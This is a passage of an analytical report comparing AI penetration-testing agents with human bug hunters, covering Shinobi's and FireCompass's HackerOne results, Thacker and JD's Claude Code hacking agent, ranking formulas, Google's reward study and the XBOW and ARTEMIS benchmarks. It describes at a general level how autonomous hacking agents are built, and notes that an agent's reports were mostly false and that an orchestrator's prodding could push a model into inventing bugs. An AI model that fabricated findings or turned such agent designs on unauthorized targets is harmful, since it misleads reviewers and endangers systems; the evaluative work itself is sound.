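Shinobi published much more than HACKBOX.AI did. Varun Uppal, a former head of product security at Sky and Net-a-Porter, founded the company, according to TechRound's *30. Shinobi Security*. The company sells AI penetration testing under the same name. Shinobi announced that its system had topped HackerOne's business leaderboard, which ranks companies only against each other, on a list dated August 10, 2026. Shinobi's text doesn't give the quarter, the country or the type of program. If the list covered the quarter then in progress, that quarter was 41 days old.

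XBOW was still on the business rankings that summer. EC-Council wrote that FireCompass ranked second for high and critical flaws in July, "ahead of XBOW". But XBOW had announced a year earlier that it would stop trying to climb the leaderboard, so a company that outranked it in 2026 had not necessarily built a better system.

Shinobi's staff ran the system on a few bug bounty programs at a time. They chose programs that had websites or APIs (interfaces that software uses to exchange data) in scope, starting with public programs and adding private ones as invitations arrived. For each target, they entered the permitted addresses and the program's restrictions. When a test required a login, they created the accounts themselves or let the system register.

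The system then studied the application, planned its attacks, and confirmed each finding before showing it to staff. It wrote up the evidence for each flaw and the steps for reproducing it. Staff checked every finding by hand and "adapted the reports slightly" for bug bounty programs. They mostly submitted high- and critical-severity findings, plus a few medium ones they thought had enough impact.

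This selection helps Shinobi under HackerOne's scoring, because serious flaws are more likely to earn the large bounties that bring the most points, and findings that staff hold back cannot incur penalties. It also saves the programs' reviewers time. But Shinobi's rank then depends on its staff's judgment as well as the system's ability, and Shinobi did not say how many findings its staff held back.

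### A different mix of flaws

Shinobi's counts by type of flaw add up to 161. (FireCompass's breakdown happens to have the same total.)

| Type of flaw | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other users' objects, such as their records or files | 62 | 38.5% |
| Authentication bypass, or getting past a login | 37 | 23.0% |
| Business logic | 17 | 10.6% |
| Missing permission checks | 14 | 8.7% |
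| Information disclosure | 11 | 6.8% |
| Exploitation of API keys, the passwords that programs use | 8 | 5.0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 6 | 3.7% |
| Making a server contact other systems | 3 | 1.9% |
| Remote code execution | 2 | 1.2% |
| SQL injection | 1 | 0.6% |
| Total | 161 | 100% |

A year earlier, in an interview published by HackerOne, Prins had given a very different list of the flaws that hackbots were good at finding: cross-site scripting, remote code execution, making a server contact other systems, and XXE, a weakness in how applications read XML files. He called these issues "deterministic", meaning that they behave predictably. Those four types account for 11 of Shinobi's 161 entries (7%), while the three types that concern who may log in, see data or perform an action account for 113 (70%).

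Some of this difference probably comes from selection. Cross-site scripting often has limited consequences, as XBOW's GlobalProtect finding did, so a company that submits mainly high and critical flaws will report less of it. Competitors with similar tools also had a year to find the easy cases, and Shinobi says it nearly stayed out of bug bounty programs because it assumed they had already been found.

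The set-up also helped because a tester who controls two accounts knows which data in them should be private, information that a validator usually lacks.

Selection is unlikely to explain the whole shift, though. Broken access control was also the largest group in FireCompass's breakdown, and FireCompass submitted many more medium-severity findings. Two companies with different methods reported the same shift, which suggests that AI agents had become better at finding these flaws by 2026.

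### An acceptance rate above 80%

Shinobi wrote that organizations had accepted "more than 80%" of its reports and that "the rest were marked as duplicates". Programs had accepted 41.5% of XBOW's reports in 2025 and 12.7% of FireCompass's. Shinobi's account implies that none of its reports were informative, not applicable or open.

Shinobi did not publish the number of reports it submitted, and it is unclear what the 161 entries are. It introduces them as vulnerabilities that the system "uncovered", which could mean any of the following:

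| What the 161 entries are | Reports submitted | Reports accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the system found | Unknown, probably fewer than 161 | Unknown |
| Submitted reports | 161 | At least 129 |
| Accepted reports | At most 201 | 161 |

Shinobi's 129 accepted reports would have earned 903 points before bounties, compared with 3,031 for XBOW's 433. Some of Shinobi's points may fall outside the ranking it led, because the counts cover the whole project and Shinobi gave no start date.

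When staff choose which findings to submit, the acceptance rate can be much higher than the system's accuracy. Suppose a system makes 1,000 findings, of which programs would accept 300, or 30%. If staff submit the 200 they trust most and programs accept 165, the published rate is 82.5%. Submitting to private programs would also raise the rate, because fewer competitors means fewer duplicates.

It is harder to avoid every informative or not applicable verdict by choosing which findings to submit. These two verdicts made up 28% of the judged reports for XBOW and 42% for FireCompass, even though both companies had people check findings before submission. Submitting only serious findings might not help much either. FireCompass reported that programs closed none of its critical findings as not applicable, but closed 4% of its high-severity findings that way, the same share as for all its reports.

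If each report has a probability p of ending as informative or not applicable, and the verdicts are independent, the chance that none of 161 reports does so is

(1 − p)¹⁶¹

That probability is about 20% if p is 1%, 4% if p is 2%, and roughly 1 in 4,000 if p is 5%. Shinobi's staff would have had to predict the programs' verdicts far better than XBOW's or FireCompass's staff did, or submit far fewer than 161 reports.

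The absence of open reports is also surprising, because HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO* that a growing share of reports needed more information or a final decision. Submissions to bug bounty platforms had grown 2.8 times since January 2025 and valid reports only 1.9 times, so the valid share had fallen by about a third.

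Shinobi's way of counting may explain the gap better than its accuracy does. It could have:

- left open reports out of the total
- counted informative reports as accepted, since the organization had agreed that they were accurate
- left out reports that its own staff closed before triage confirmed them
- rounded a small remainder away, as the chart's plain split of 80% and 20% suggests.

None of these would be unusual in a marketing post, but each would mean the rate can't be compared with the rates calculated for XBOW and FireCompass. A table of outcomes would settle the question, and Shinobi's Signal could settle part of it, because a score below the maximum of 7 would reveal invalid reports, though not informative ones.

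### Whether agents find business logic flaws

Shinobi's second claim matters more for the comparison with people. Prins had told CyberScoop in 2025 that a loophole in a workflow is "very hard for an AI to find", but Shinobi wrote that its experience had been "the opposite", provided the AI has the right context and tools and can reason about an application before attacking it.

Shinobi's *Using AI to find logic flaws* (August 2025) described an agent that had found a logic flaw in a popular web application. Mound (2026), in *Chaining Five Business Logic Flaws to Steal $999,999*, reported that the system had combined five flaws in a payment application called ShinoPay, without human help, to get past a $10,000 approval limit. The name suggests that Shinobi built ShinoPay for the demonstration. If so, the system was searching an application that Shinobi knew contained such flaws, which is easier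 than searching one that may have none.

The HackerOne counts come from real applications, but how many of them are business logic flaws depends on the definition. Shinobi's table lists 17. Security Boulevard's *Are There IDORs Lurking in Your Code?* (2026) also classifies IDORs (insecure direct object references, which let a user reach someone else's object through its identifier) as business logic flaws. Adding Shinobi's 62 IDORs raises the total to 79, almost half of the 161.

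Shinobi uses both definitions. Its table lists the two types separately, but its text describes two cases of exposed customer data and then introduces a third case, of remote code execution, by saying that "not every finding was a business logic issue", which implies that the first two were. Neither of those two resembles the refund process or approval step that HackerOne's executives have in mind. Shinobi describes none of the 17 findings that its table puts in the narrower category.

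The narrower definition is more useful here. An agent can look for IDORs by testing whether each page that takes an identifier checks that the user may see the object requested. Security Boulevard describes a language model doing this for a list of 500 such points in an application's code. To find a flaw in a refund process, the agent first has to work out what the company wants to allow, which differs between companies.

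HackerOne now makes much the same distinction. In *Why the Best Researchers Are Thriving in the Age of AI*, a marketing article for the company, Miller wrote that AI is "worst at" business logic flaws but "genuinely strong" at broken access control, which was not on Prins's list in 2025. Shinobi's largest group of findings therefore no longer contradicts HackerOne's position, and the remaining disagreement is about the 17.

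If programs accepted even a few of Shinobi's 17 business logic flaws, AI agents with human reviewers can find some of these flaws in live applications. That would not contradict Prins, who said only that they were very hard to find. Shinobi did not break down its acceptance rate by type, however. If the 161 entries are submitted reports, up to 32 were duplicates, and all 17 business logic flaws could be among them. FireCompass listed six business logic flaws among its own 161 entries, so Shinobi may have been better at finding them, but each company classified its own entries.

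The counts also can't show whether people are better at finding business logic flaws. The 10.6% share depends on how many of these flaws the applications contained and how many other findings Shinobi reported. A comparison would need the number of these flaws that human researchers found in the same applications and the number that Shinobi missed.

Sprague told Help Net Security that people still have an advantage with flaws that depend on how a business operates, though she would not predict how long it would last. She cited HackerOne's 2026 survey of researchers, in which 72% named business logic as their fastest-growing category, and called this evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive". It is weaker evidence of a human advantage than she said, because 85% of the respondents were also building their AI skills, and some of the growth may come from their AI tools.

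Both sides have a commercial reason for their view. Shinobi advertises that its product finds "complex business-logic flaws", and a customer who believes this has less reason to hire people. HackerOne's business depends on organizations continuing to pay a crowd of researchers. In HackerOne's 2025 interview, Prins was asked why a customer shouldn't buy a hackbot and skip the bounty program.

Sprague's and Shinobi's accounts overlap more than the marketing suggests. Sprague said that a model can help test for these flaws but that "someone needs to provide the relevant context", and Shinobi also said that success depends on the right context. But Shinobi says its system works out an application's purpose by exploring it, while Sprague expects an experienced person to supply the details that matter. Shinobi's staff gave the system scopes, program rules and some accounts. The 17 findings are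 much stronger evidence for Shinobi's view if staff told the system nothing about what each business meant to allow, but the company hasn't published its instructions.

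## A two-person team's hacking agent and its 126 findings

XBOW, FireCompass and Shinobi did not publish how many findings their staff rejected before submission. Two independent researchers, Thacker and JD, came closer in *The Bug Bounty Singularity* (July 2026). They describe an AI agent they built in the first half of the year and give the share of its findings that were false at two stages. Their evidence is 126 vulnerabilities, 88 of them rated high or critical, and they don't claim a leaderboard rank.

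Both men were experienced bug hunters. Joseph Thacker hunts bugs full-time and has submitted more than 1,400 vulnerabilities through HackerOne and Bugcrowd, according to his website. JD works full-time as a cardiologist, but he also specializes in flaws in the code that websites run in a visitor's browser. He explained his methods in April on Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast (2026), which Thacker co-hosts.

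### Building the agent

Both had spent a year writing "skills" for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A skill is a set of instructions the agent loads for a particular kind of task. Thacker's skills covered searching widely across a company's systems and testing its servers, while JD's covered reading an application's browser code in depth. They merged the two sets, gave the agent a list of bug bounty targets and left it running on cloud computers.

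On the first night, the agent used a quarter of their tokens, the units of text by which AI companies meter their models, and filled a dashboard with mostly worthless reports. Yet with the same instructions, it had found real flaws when the two men ran it on their own machines. When they watched it work, they realized that they had been steering it in those earlier runs, telling it to retry a request or drop a dull page. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the instructions stayed the same and the results got much worse once the experts stopped steering.

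They then rebuilt, piece by piece, what they had been doing by hand. They sent a live log of everything the agent did to a chat channel, where they could see it abandoning each target after about twenty minutes. A loop that turned every result into new tasks kept it working for hours, and sometimes a later pass proved a flaw that an earlier one had dismissed. But the loop also wasted hours on sites with little to test, so they added an orchestrator, a second agent that watched the first and decided when to move on. On promising targets the orchestrator sent encouragement such as "there is definitely a bug here. find it!" (A message like that could also push a language model into inventing a bug. Thacker and JD don't report whether it did.)

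The team says quality improved most when the agent could stay logged in to the applications it tested. Someone without an account can't reach most of the flaws that let one user see or change another's data.

### How 40% becomes 89%

After a few weeks, Thacker and JD found that roughly 80% of the agent's findings were false. Prins had warned in 2025 that false findings look real because a language model writes them, and that many people who build hackbots would lack good validators. Thacker and JD built a validator, a second agent whose only job was to disprove the first one's claims. The share of false findings then fell to about 60%.

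That is still far above the 0 to 10% de Moor gave for XBOW, probably in part because many of the flaws their agent looked for are hard to check automatically.

The validator's contribution is easier to see in odds. Before it ran, there was one real finding for every four false ones, and afterwards there were two for every three:

(2 ÷ 3) ÷ (1 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.7

A real finding was therefore about 2.7 times as likely as a false one to pass the validator, regardless of how many real findings it wrongly rejected.

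The 126 reports fared as follows.

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted or still under review | 77 | 61.1% |
| Duplicate | 35 | 27.8% |
| Informative or not applicable | 14 | 11.1% |
| Total | 126 | 100% |

Thacker and JD add the first two rows and conclude that 112 of the 126 findings, or 89%, were "confirmed real". They call this an amazing true-positive rate for a system that "two guys point at a target and walk away from". But it can't be the system's own rate if 60% of its findings were false even after validation. Most of those false findings must have been removed before submission, most likely by the two men. HackerOne requires a human check, and Thacker writes in *The Agentic Hacking Era* (2026) that he finds it easy to dismiss Claude's false alarms because experts have seen hundreds or thousands of bugs and non-bugs.

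The odds that a finding was real rose from 2:3 to 112:14, a factor of 12. On these figures, the last step separated real findings from false ones more than four times as well as the validator did. Some of the gain may come from later versions of the agent, although JD wrote in July that they still had "plenty of false positives".

Suppose that nobody ever discarded a real finding. Working backwards from the 112 gives these counts:

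| Where the count starts | Findings | Real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent found | 560 | 112 | 20% |
| What the validator let through | 280 | 112 | 40% |
| What the two men submitted | 126 | 112 | 89% |

All three rows describe the same agent and the same 112 flaws. A company that published only the last row could truthfully advertise 89%, but a buyer who ran the product without an expert would get 40%.

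The actual totals must have been larger, because Thacker and JD mention that the dashboard once listed thousands of findings. If 20% of 2,000 findings were real, there would be 400 flaws, more than three times what they reported. Many may have been repeats or too minor to submit, or the 20% may have come from a better batch.

"Confirmed" is also too strong a word for the 112. The 77 include reports that no program had judged yet, and a duplicate doesn't always match a valid report, as FireCompass's results showed. The 14 rejections are more informative. They make up between 11% of the judged reports, if programs had ruled on all 126, and 29%, if they had ruled on none of the 77. The true figure is probably nearer 11%, since the 77 also include triaged reports and paid bounties. XBOW's figure was 28%, so the two men chose what to submit at least about as well as XBOW's security team did.

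The AI agents that review the design software company Figma's own code also had low raw accuracy at first, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. Only 15% of what they flagged was a real problem. That rose to 80% after people labelled eight weeks of false positives by hand. Figma used human judgment to improve the system itself, so the 80% is better evidence of what its agents can do on their own than the 89% is for Thacker and JD's agent.

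### What the 126 findings include

Thacker and JD get 126 by adding the findings they describe in their post to 64 reports they filed together on HackerOne. The rest went to Google's bounty program and others, or directly to the affected companies. The total is based on who filed each report, so it doesn't show how much of the work the agent did.

In a newsletter, Thacker credits the agent system with all 126 findings, but in the post he credits two of the most serious to "claude code, xssdoctor, and I" (xssdoctor is JD's online name). One of those two findings began with material Thacker had collected during earlier research on Google. The two men carried out several of the steps that followed, and Claude Code discovered the step that gave the widest access. They don't say how many of the other findings also needed direct human work.

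Some of the 126 findings may have come from supervised sessions. In March, Thacker wrote that he had found 15 vulnerabilities in six weeks using Claude Code as his main hacking aid. His setup let him inspect and edit the agent's work in his usual testing tool. Those six weeks fall within the five months, but he doesn't say whether the 15 are among the 126.

Three of the findings in the post came from a different agent, FUZZ E, which the company Autonomous Cyber ran overnight against targets Thacker had picked. He says this "wasn't our hackbot", but it is unclear whether the total of 126 includes those findings. Removing the three, all rated high, would make little difference, leaving 123 findings, of which 85 (69%) were high or critical.

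More importantly, at least 72 of the 126 findings have no description, because besides those three the post has only four detailed accounts and 47 short entries. Judging by how Thacker and JD describe the affected companies, 20 of the 47 short entries concern four organizations: a bank, a credit card company, a food and drink group and a provider of security monitoring. The agent tended to find several flaws in a weak target, so the number of findings depends heavily on which companies were on the list.

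The severity ratings (49 critical, 39 high, 31 medium, 3 low and 4 without a rating) come from different programs, and some look like the authors' own. For example, an entry labelled medium, which earned $240, has the severity code S1, which is more serious on Google's scale than the S2 given to an entry labelled critical.

### Dividing the credit

The two experts wrote down their own methods as instructions, listed the targets, watched the logs, and redesigned the system each time they saw it fail. They also did some of the hacking and almost certainly made the final selection. Thacker says that choosing where to point the agent takes "decent taste". The count of findings does not reflect any of this work, most of which would be hard for a newcomer to do.

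The results collapsed without the experts, but they also depended on the model, and a better one produced a jump. JD writes that agents had only sped up the two men's work until Anthropic released Claude 4.6, after which the agents began to find bugs independently. That fits the surge HackerOne saw from February.

When two ingredients depend on each other like this, no single division of the credit is correct. Suppose that in a given number of hours the experts alone would find 30 flaws, beginners with the agent would find 10, and the experts with the agent find 126. Then:

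- the agent adds 126 − 30 = 96 to what the experts can do
- the experts add 126 − 10 = 116 to what the agent can do for beginners

The two contributions add up to 212, far more than the 126 flaws found. Someone selling the agent can correctly claim 76% of the result, and someone selling the experts' time can correctly claim 92%.

Thacker's past record gives a rough idea of the first baseline, though it doesn't include the hours he worked. In January, Thacker (2026) wrote that he had been doing bug bounties for five or six years. Spread over that time, his 1,400 submissions come to about 100 every five months, not far below the 126 that he and JD reported together. His older reports may have been less serious, and the agent presumably took up much less of his time. But the count alone doesn't show that the agent made him more productive, and the two men didn't publish a record of their hours,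 which could show it.

Other evidence is also mixed. PentesterLab, a company that teaches people to find flaws in code, argued in its review of the project that most of the work of making a model useful "sits around the model", in logs, persistence, logging in, target selection and validation (PentesterLab, 2026). The same review describes a test in which thorough coverage mattered more than the strength of the model. Eddie Zhang tried several AI methods on an unpublished flaw. An open-source hacking agent called Strix missed it after almost 12 hours, and leading models found it only some of the time. A model running on Zhang's own hardware found it every time, because a simple program made it read the code file by file.

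By contrast, *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities with little more than a trivial script. This suggests that more of the credit belongs to the model, although Carlini's work started from source code, which outsiders testing a live website rarely have. In August, PentesterLab (2026) reported that a team called Winfunc was removing instructions from its system because newer models no longer needed them. Deciding where to look and what evidence to demand still mattered, and these are two of the things Thacker and JD supplied.

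### Who could repeat it

Thacker and JD believe that "any skilled hacker" can now spend hundreds of dollars on tokens and find flaws worth thousands. The bounty amounts they report for their own agent total about $53,000, including one of $15,000. In *This is How They Tell Me Bug Bounty Ends*, Thacker had earlier defined a turning point for hackbots as the point at which running one costs less than the bounties it earns. XBOW had not reached it in mid-2025, but Thacker and JD apparently did, if the cost of their own labour is excluded.

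JD argues that if two people could do this, one of them with a full-time job in medicine, many others can too. The argument is sound for people with similar experience, but it gives little reason to think anyone else could. Thacker wrote in February that "anyone can build a hackbot right now", but in March he rejected the idea that a grandmother could use one successfully, because she couldn't tell real findings from false ones. He did think beginners might make money for a couple of months, since tokens were cheap and even minor bugs paid.

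Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, expects expertise to matter less. After two agents in his experiment built working attacks on a flaw with no public examples to copy, he argued for preparing for a future where a group is limited by how many tokens it can process, regardless of how many hackers it employs. His agents had a clear sign of success, which Thacker and JD's agent often lacked. About that agent's findings, 60% were false, which shows how much judgment was still missing. Thacker and JD don't report giving the system to a beginner, which would most directly test how much of that judgment the agent can do without.

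## Microsoft's change from ranking by points to ranking by payouts

In a ranking by points, a researcher can reach first place by submitting many unpaid or minor reports. Ranking researchers by the money they earn would prevent this. Microsoft, which runs its own bug bounty programs, switched to ranking by payouts in 2026. Whether the new ranking measures skill any better depends on how bounty amounts are set.

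### Microsoft's reasons

On February 6, 2026, Microsoft announced that from July it would rank its "Most Valuable Researchers" by the bounties they had earned. Tom Gallagher, a vice president of engineering, explained the decision in Microsoft's *From points to payouts* (2026). Microsoft had offered bounties for only some of its products, so it used points to recognize valuable reports about all of them. In December 2025 it extended bounties to many more products, which reduced the need for points.

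Gallagher wrote that a single measure would be easier for researchers to understand. He also called money a "more consistent signal", tied to the severity of a flaw and to "real security outcomes".

Microsoft's *We value your research* sets out the new rules. The annual list, published in July, ranks the top 100 researchers by their total bounties from July 1 to June 30. Another list, published in January, covers July to December. Bounties are counted from the date Microsoft decides the award, so a slow decision can move a flaw into the next year's list. Researchers whose valid reports earned no bounty can appear on a separate, unranked page.

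Microsoft also publishes a top ten for each eligible bounty program, and these lists can include people outside the overall top 100. They are probably better evidence of skill than the overall list, because everyone in a program's top ten has searched similar products for similar bounties. But each list creates another first place to advertise, which is also a problem with HackerOne's many filters.

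### Whether an AI system is on the list

Microsoft's first annual list ranked by payouts was due in July 2026. It is unclear whether any AI system or AI company is on it, and the names alone might not be enough to tell. Microsoft lists researchers as anonymous by default and accepts aliases, so an AI company could appear under its product's name, an employee's name or no name.

The same difficulty affects the older points-based lists. Microsoft's *Congratulations to the top MSRC 2026 Q1 security researchers!* (2026) names the top three researchers overall and in each of four product areas for January to March. Anonymous researchers hold three of these 15 places. None of the other names recognizably belongs to an AI system, though several are aliases.

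XBOW is a plausible candidate for the July list. In *Three Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Software Identified Autonomously by XBOW*, Waisman (2026) reported that Microsoft credited XBOW with finding three critical flaws, one in its Devices Pricing Program and two in Bing. All three allowed remote code execution, and XBOW found them without access to source code. They are much more serious than the GlobalProtect flaw XBOW highlighted in 2025. However, Waisman did not give the bounties or a rank, and Microsoft's credit confirms the flaws but doesn't show how much of the work XBOW's staff did.

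### Three other formulas

HackenProof and Intigriti, two bug bounty platforms, base their points on severity. Google ranks researchers by payouts, as Microsoft now does. The table draws on HackenProof's *Points Guide*, Intigriti's *Leaderboard, reputation and streak*, and Google's *0x0A Leaderboard*.

| Ranking | Valid report | Duplicate | Other rejected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackenProof | 10 points for low severity, 30 for medium, 50 for high, 100 for critical, plus the bounty divided by 100 | 5 | 2 for informative, 0 for out of scope, −5 for not applicable, −20 for spam |
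| Intigriti | 5 points for low severity, 20 for medium, 25 for high, 40 for critical, 50 for exceptional | A fifth of the original's points, if the original was valid | 0 |
| Google | The reward | Nothing without a reward | Nothing without a reward |

HackerOne gives an unpaid report 7 points whether the flaw is trivial or critical. The two severity formulas correct this but have other weaknesses. HackenProof gives 5 points for a duplicate and 2 for an informative report, so XBOW's 208 duplicates and 209 informative reports from 2025 would have earned 1,458 points there, nearly as many as 15 critical flaws earn before bounties. HackenProof also gives up to 80 points for filling in a profile, as many as for eight low-severity flaws.

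Intigriti never deducts points, so a researcher can submit doubtful findings without falling in the ranking. It calculates a separate validity ratio, the share of a researcher's submissions that were valid, but counts informative reports and duplicates of valid reports as valid. By that definition, up to 96% of XBOW's judged reports and 95% of FireCompass's would have been valid. Programs had accepted 49% of XBOW's and 14% of FireCompass's, so the validity ratio isn't much help in comparing the two.

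Google's list ranks 1,680 researchers but does not show how much each has earned. The researcher in fourth place on the all-time list joined in June 2024 and ranks ahead of members who joined in 2020 and 2021. A relative newcomer with large enough rewards can overtake people with much longer records.

### How the order reverses

In a hypothetical example, researcher A has 200 accepted reports of low-severity flaws, all to VDPs that pay nothing. Researcher B has 15 accepted reports of critical flaws, each of which earned a top bounty, for a total of $150,000. The organizations have fixed all of the flaws that A and B reported.

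| Formula | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne reputation | 200 × 7 = 1,400 | 15 × 57 = 855 | A |
| HackenProof | 200 × 10 = 2,000 | 15 × 100 + 150,000 ÷ 100 = 3,000 | B |
| Intigriti | 200 × 5 = 1,000 | 15 × 40 = 600 | A |
| Google or Microsoft | $0 | $150,000 | B |

Each researcher comes first under two of the formulas, even though their work is the same in every row. The order also depends on the severity of the flaws. If A's flaws had all been of medium severity, A would have 6,000 points on HackenProof and would lead there too.

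If A's 200 flaws had also been critical, A would have found 13 times as many critical flaws as B, but a ranking by money would still put B first. Such a ranking ignores serious unpaid reports as well as minor ones.

### What ranking by money repairs and what it leaves

Ranking by payouts does stop one researcher from overtaking another through volume alone. Under that system, XBOW's many reports to VDPs in 2025 would not have raised its rank, because VDPs don't pay bounties. A company that pays $10,000 for a report also has more reason to check that the flaw matters than one that pays nothing.

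But Microsoft also sets the bounty amounts. Eckert, Miyashita and Harden (2025), of Microsoft's bounty team, wrote that they "prioritize awards in areas that matter most to our customers". A bounty therefore reflects a flaw's importance to Microsoft, which can differ from how hard the flaw was to find. A flaw that is easy to find in an important product can earn more than a difficult one in a product few people use.

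Prices can also change from month to month. Microsoft offered 50% more for critical flaws in certain scenarios between August 4 and October 4, 2025, according to iTnews' *Microsoft raises Zero Day Quest bug bounties to US$5 million* (2025). A qualifying flaw normally worth $20,000 could earn $30,000 in September. On a platform like HackerOne, where many companies set their own prices, a ranking by money would favour hackers who worked for the richest ones. HackerOne avoids this by comparing each bounty with the program's own average.

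A high rank can also bring access to more bounties. Researchers who did well in Microsoft's autumn challenge could earn invitations to a closed hacking event in spring 2026, and Microsoft says its leaderboards help it find people to invite. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026) reported that live hacking initiatives of this kind added $2.3 million to the $20 million that Microsoft paid in the year to June 2026. On Intigriti, points and the validity ratio also influence who gets into private programs.

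A ranking by money ignores time and cost, as HackerOne's reputation does, but it makes luck matter more. Microsoft paid an average of about $7,900 for each of 2,531 reports that year, and its largest award was $200,000, about 25 times the average. Suppose $100,000 of B's $150,000 came from one flaw. If someone else had reported that flaw an hour earlier, B would be just as skilled, but B's total would fall by two-thirds, to $50,000. On HackerOne, B would lose 57 points and gain 2 for the duplicate, dropping only from 855 to 800.

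Disputes over payment now also affect rank. eSecurity Planet describes a researcher, Nightmare Eclipse, who accused Microsoft of mishandling reports and withholding bounties. Under the old formula, an unpaid bounty would not by itself have reduced a researcher's points.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

Reward sizes also influence which flaws researchers look for. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied this with internal data from Google, where most of them work. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for the least sensitive tier unchanged.

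The study compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July to December 2024. It covers 957 separate vulnerabilities found by 487 researchers, and another 367 found by 199 researchers in two Google programs whose rewards did not change. If those two programs had also improved, the cause would probably have been something other than the reward increase.

| Type of finding | Per month before | Per month after | Average reward before | Average reward after |
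|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.88 | 15.33 | $2,292 | $7,558 |
| Exceptional report, in the reviewers' judgment | 1.50 | 4.67 | $5,064 | $13,017 |

Flaws in the most sensitive systems also increased, by three a month. The two programs with unchanged rewards showed no significant change for any type of flaw.

Wang and colleagues express the response to the new prices as an elasticity:

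elasticity = percentage change in findings ÷ percentage change in average reward

For exceptional reports, this ratio is 211 ÷ 157 = 1.34, so their number grew faster than the pay for them. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 5.39, because it is based on about 27 exceptional reports before the pay increase and 28 after it. For flaws of high or critical severity, the ratio is 55 ÷ 230 = 0.24.

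After the reward increase, about as many people as before submitted their first report each month, but a small group of these newcomers was unusually productive. Most of the newcomers who found the more valuable flaws had not come from other Google programs. Researchers who had taken part before the increase also found more of these flaws. Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professionals, who go where the pay is good, from people who report flaws they happen to find while using Google's products. The second group is larger and responds little to higher rewards.

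There is moderate evidence that the higher rewards caused these changes. Google did not assign the increase at random, and researchers may have had other reasons to search harder in late 2024. The total number of flaws rose by about 13 a month, but a statistical test showed no clear sudden jump in July. The same test did show a jump for the most sensitive systems, where rewards had risen most. Wang and colleagues consider this their closest evidence of cause and effect, but warn that an outside event could explain it.

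If the rewards were the cause, a rank depends on what researchers consider worth their time as well as on their ability. Wang and colleagues suggest that the established professionals may always have been able to find the more valuable flaws, and started looking for them once the pay justified the effort. The professionals' results before July 2024 would then have understated their skill. Google's all-time ranking by money also combines the two periods, although a flaw found in June 2024 could have earned less than a third of what it would have earned in August.

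The study measures human effort in 2024. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis that December partly because AI tools for finding bugs became much more common in 2025. Companies that sell such tools may respond to payouts differently, since many of them want a high rank even without payment, as XBOW's unpaid reports suggest. To lead Microsoft's list, such a company would have to look for flaws with high payouts, and it would probably face more competition from professionals there.

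## Tests that give people and agents the same tasks

A researcher's leaderboard total, in points or money, depends on which targets they choose and how long they work. A direct comparison of skill removes those choices by having people and AI systems attack the same targets under a known time limit. The organizers also count what each missed. XBOW ran such a test a year before it took first place on HackerOne, and university researchers ran a more realistic one in 2025.

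### XBOW's 104 challenges

XBOW commissioned 104 web security challenges from penetration testing firms. Each challenge contains a flaw and a flag, a hidden piece of text that proves the solver has exploited the flaw. Waisman (2024) explained in *XBOW validation benchmarks* that the firms received a list of flaw types to cover and designed the challenges themselves.

XBOW then hired five penetration testers (one principal, one staff, two senior and one junior) and gave them 40 hours to solve as many challenges as they could. Its system attempted the same challenges without human help. De Moor published the results on August 5, 2024. The counts below are calculated from his percentages.

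| | Solved | Share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW | 88 | 85% | 28 minutes |
| Principal tester | 88 | 85% | 40 hours |
| Staff tester | 61 | 59% | 40 hours |
| All five testers combined | 91 | 87.5% | 40 hours each |

The principal tester was Federico Muttis, who had more than 20 years of experience and is the only tester de Moor names. The other four testers together solved three challenges that Muttis did not. XBOW's claim to match "a top human pentester" therefore rests on a comparison with one man, and another principal tester might have scored 75% or 95%.

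Muttis and XBOW reached the same total, but Muttis solved more of the hardest challenges, and XBOW beat all five people on the easy and medium ones. A HackerOne rank has no such breakdown because nobody grades the difficulty of the targets.

The difference in time is harder to interpret. XBOW finished 104 challenges in 28 minutes, an average of 16 seconds each, so it almost certainly worked on many at once. The 28 minutes therefore doesn't measure how much computing it used. FireCompass reports that its own agent took roughly 19 minutes per challenge on the same set, which would total about 33 hours if done one at a time. The testers had only 23 minutes per challenge on average, so some may have run out of time on challenges they could have solved.

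XBOW (2026) later described the test more generously, writing in March 2026 that it had matched a principal tester's "40-hour manual assessment". But every challenge in the test had a solution, and the only penalty for a wrong guess was lost time. Someone who assesses a customer's website doesn't know whether it contains a flaw, and has to avoid raising false alarms.

XBOW published the challenges in November 2024 and asked AI developers not to train models on them. Other companies have since caught up. FireCompass says that its agent solved 100 of the 104 at the first attempt and the other four on retries. Penetrify, another vendor, says that XBOW itself now considers the set largely solved. Newer models are better at hacking, but their training data may also include solutions to the challenges. XBOW's original score of 85% doesn't have this problem, because the challenges were still private.

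The set has also decayed. 0sec (2026) found that 39 of the 104 challenges no longer build from the original files. Its agent, pwnkit, solved 45, which is 43% of the full set or 69% of those that still worked. On a repaired copy it reached 87.5%, the same as XBOW's five testers combined, but this counts every challenge that the agent solved in at least one of 74 runs. If an agent has a probability p of solving a challenge in one run, its chance of solving it at least once in n runs is

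1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that solves a challenge in 5% of runs has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 74 runs, so it can get credit for a challenge it nearly always fails. FireCompass avoids this by reporting its first-attempt score separately.

### ARTEMIS on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten professionals and a set of AI agents on the live computer science network of a large research university, which had about 8,000 hosts (connected machines). They planted no flaws in it. Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and a virtual machine to work from. The AI agents used the same type of virtual machine.

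Lin and colleagues built ARTEMIS, one of the agents in the test. In ARTEMIS, a supervising agent hands tasks to sub-agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submission. One version ran entirely on GPT-5, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Each valid finding earned points for technical complexity and for severity:

score = sum of (complexity + severity weight)

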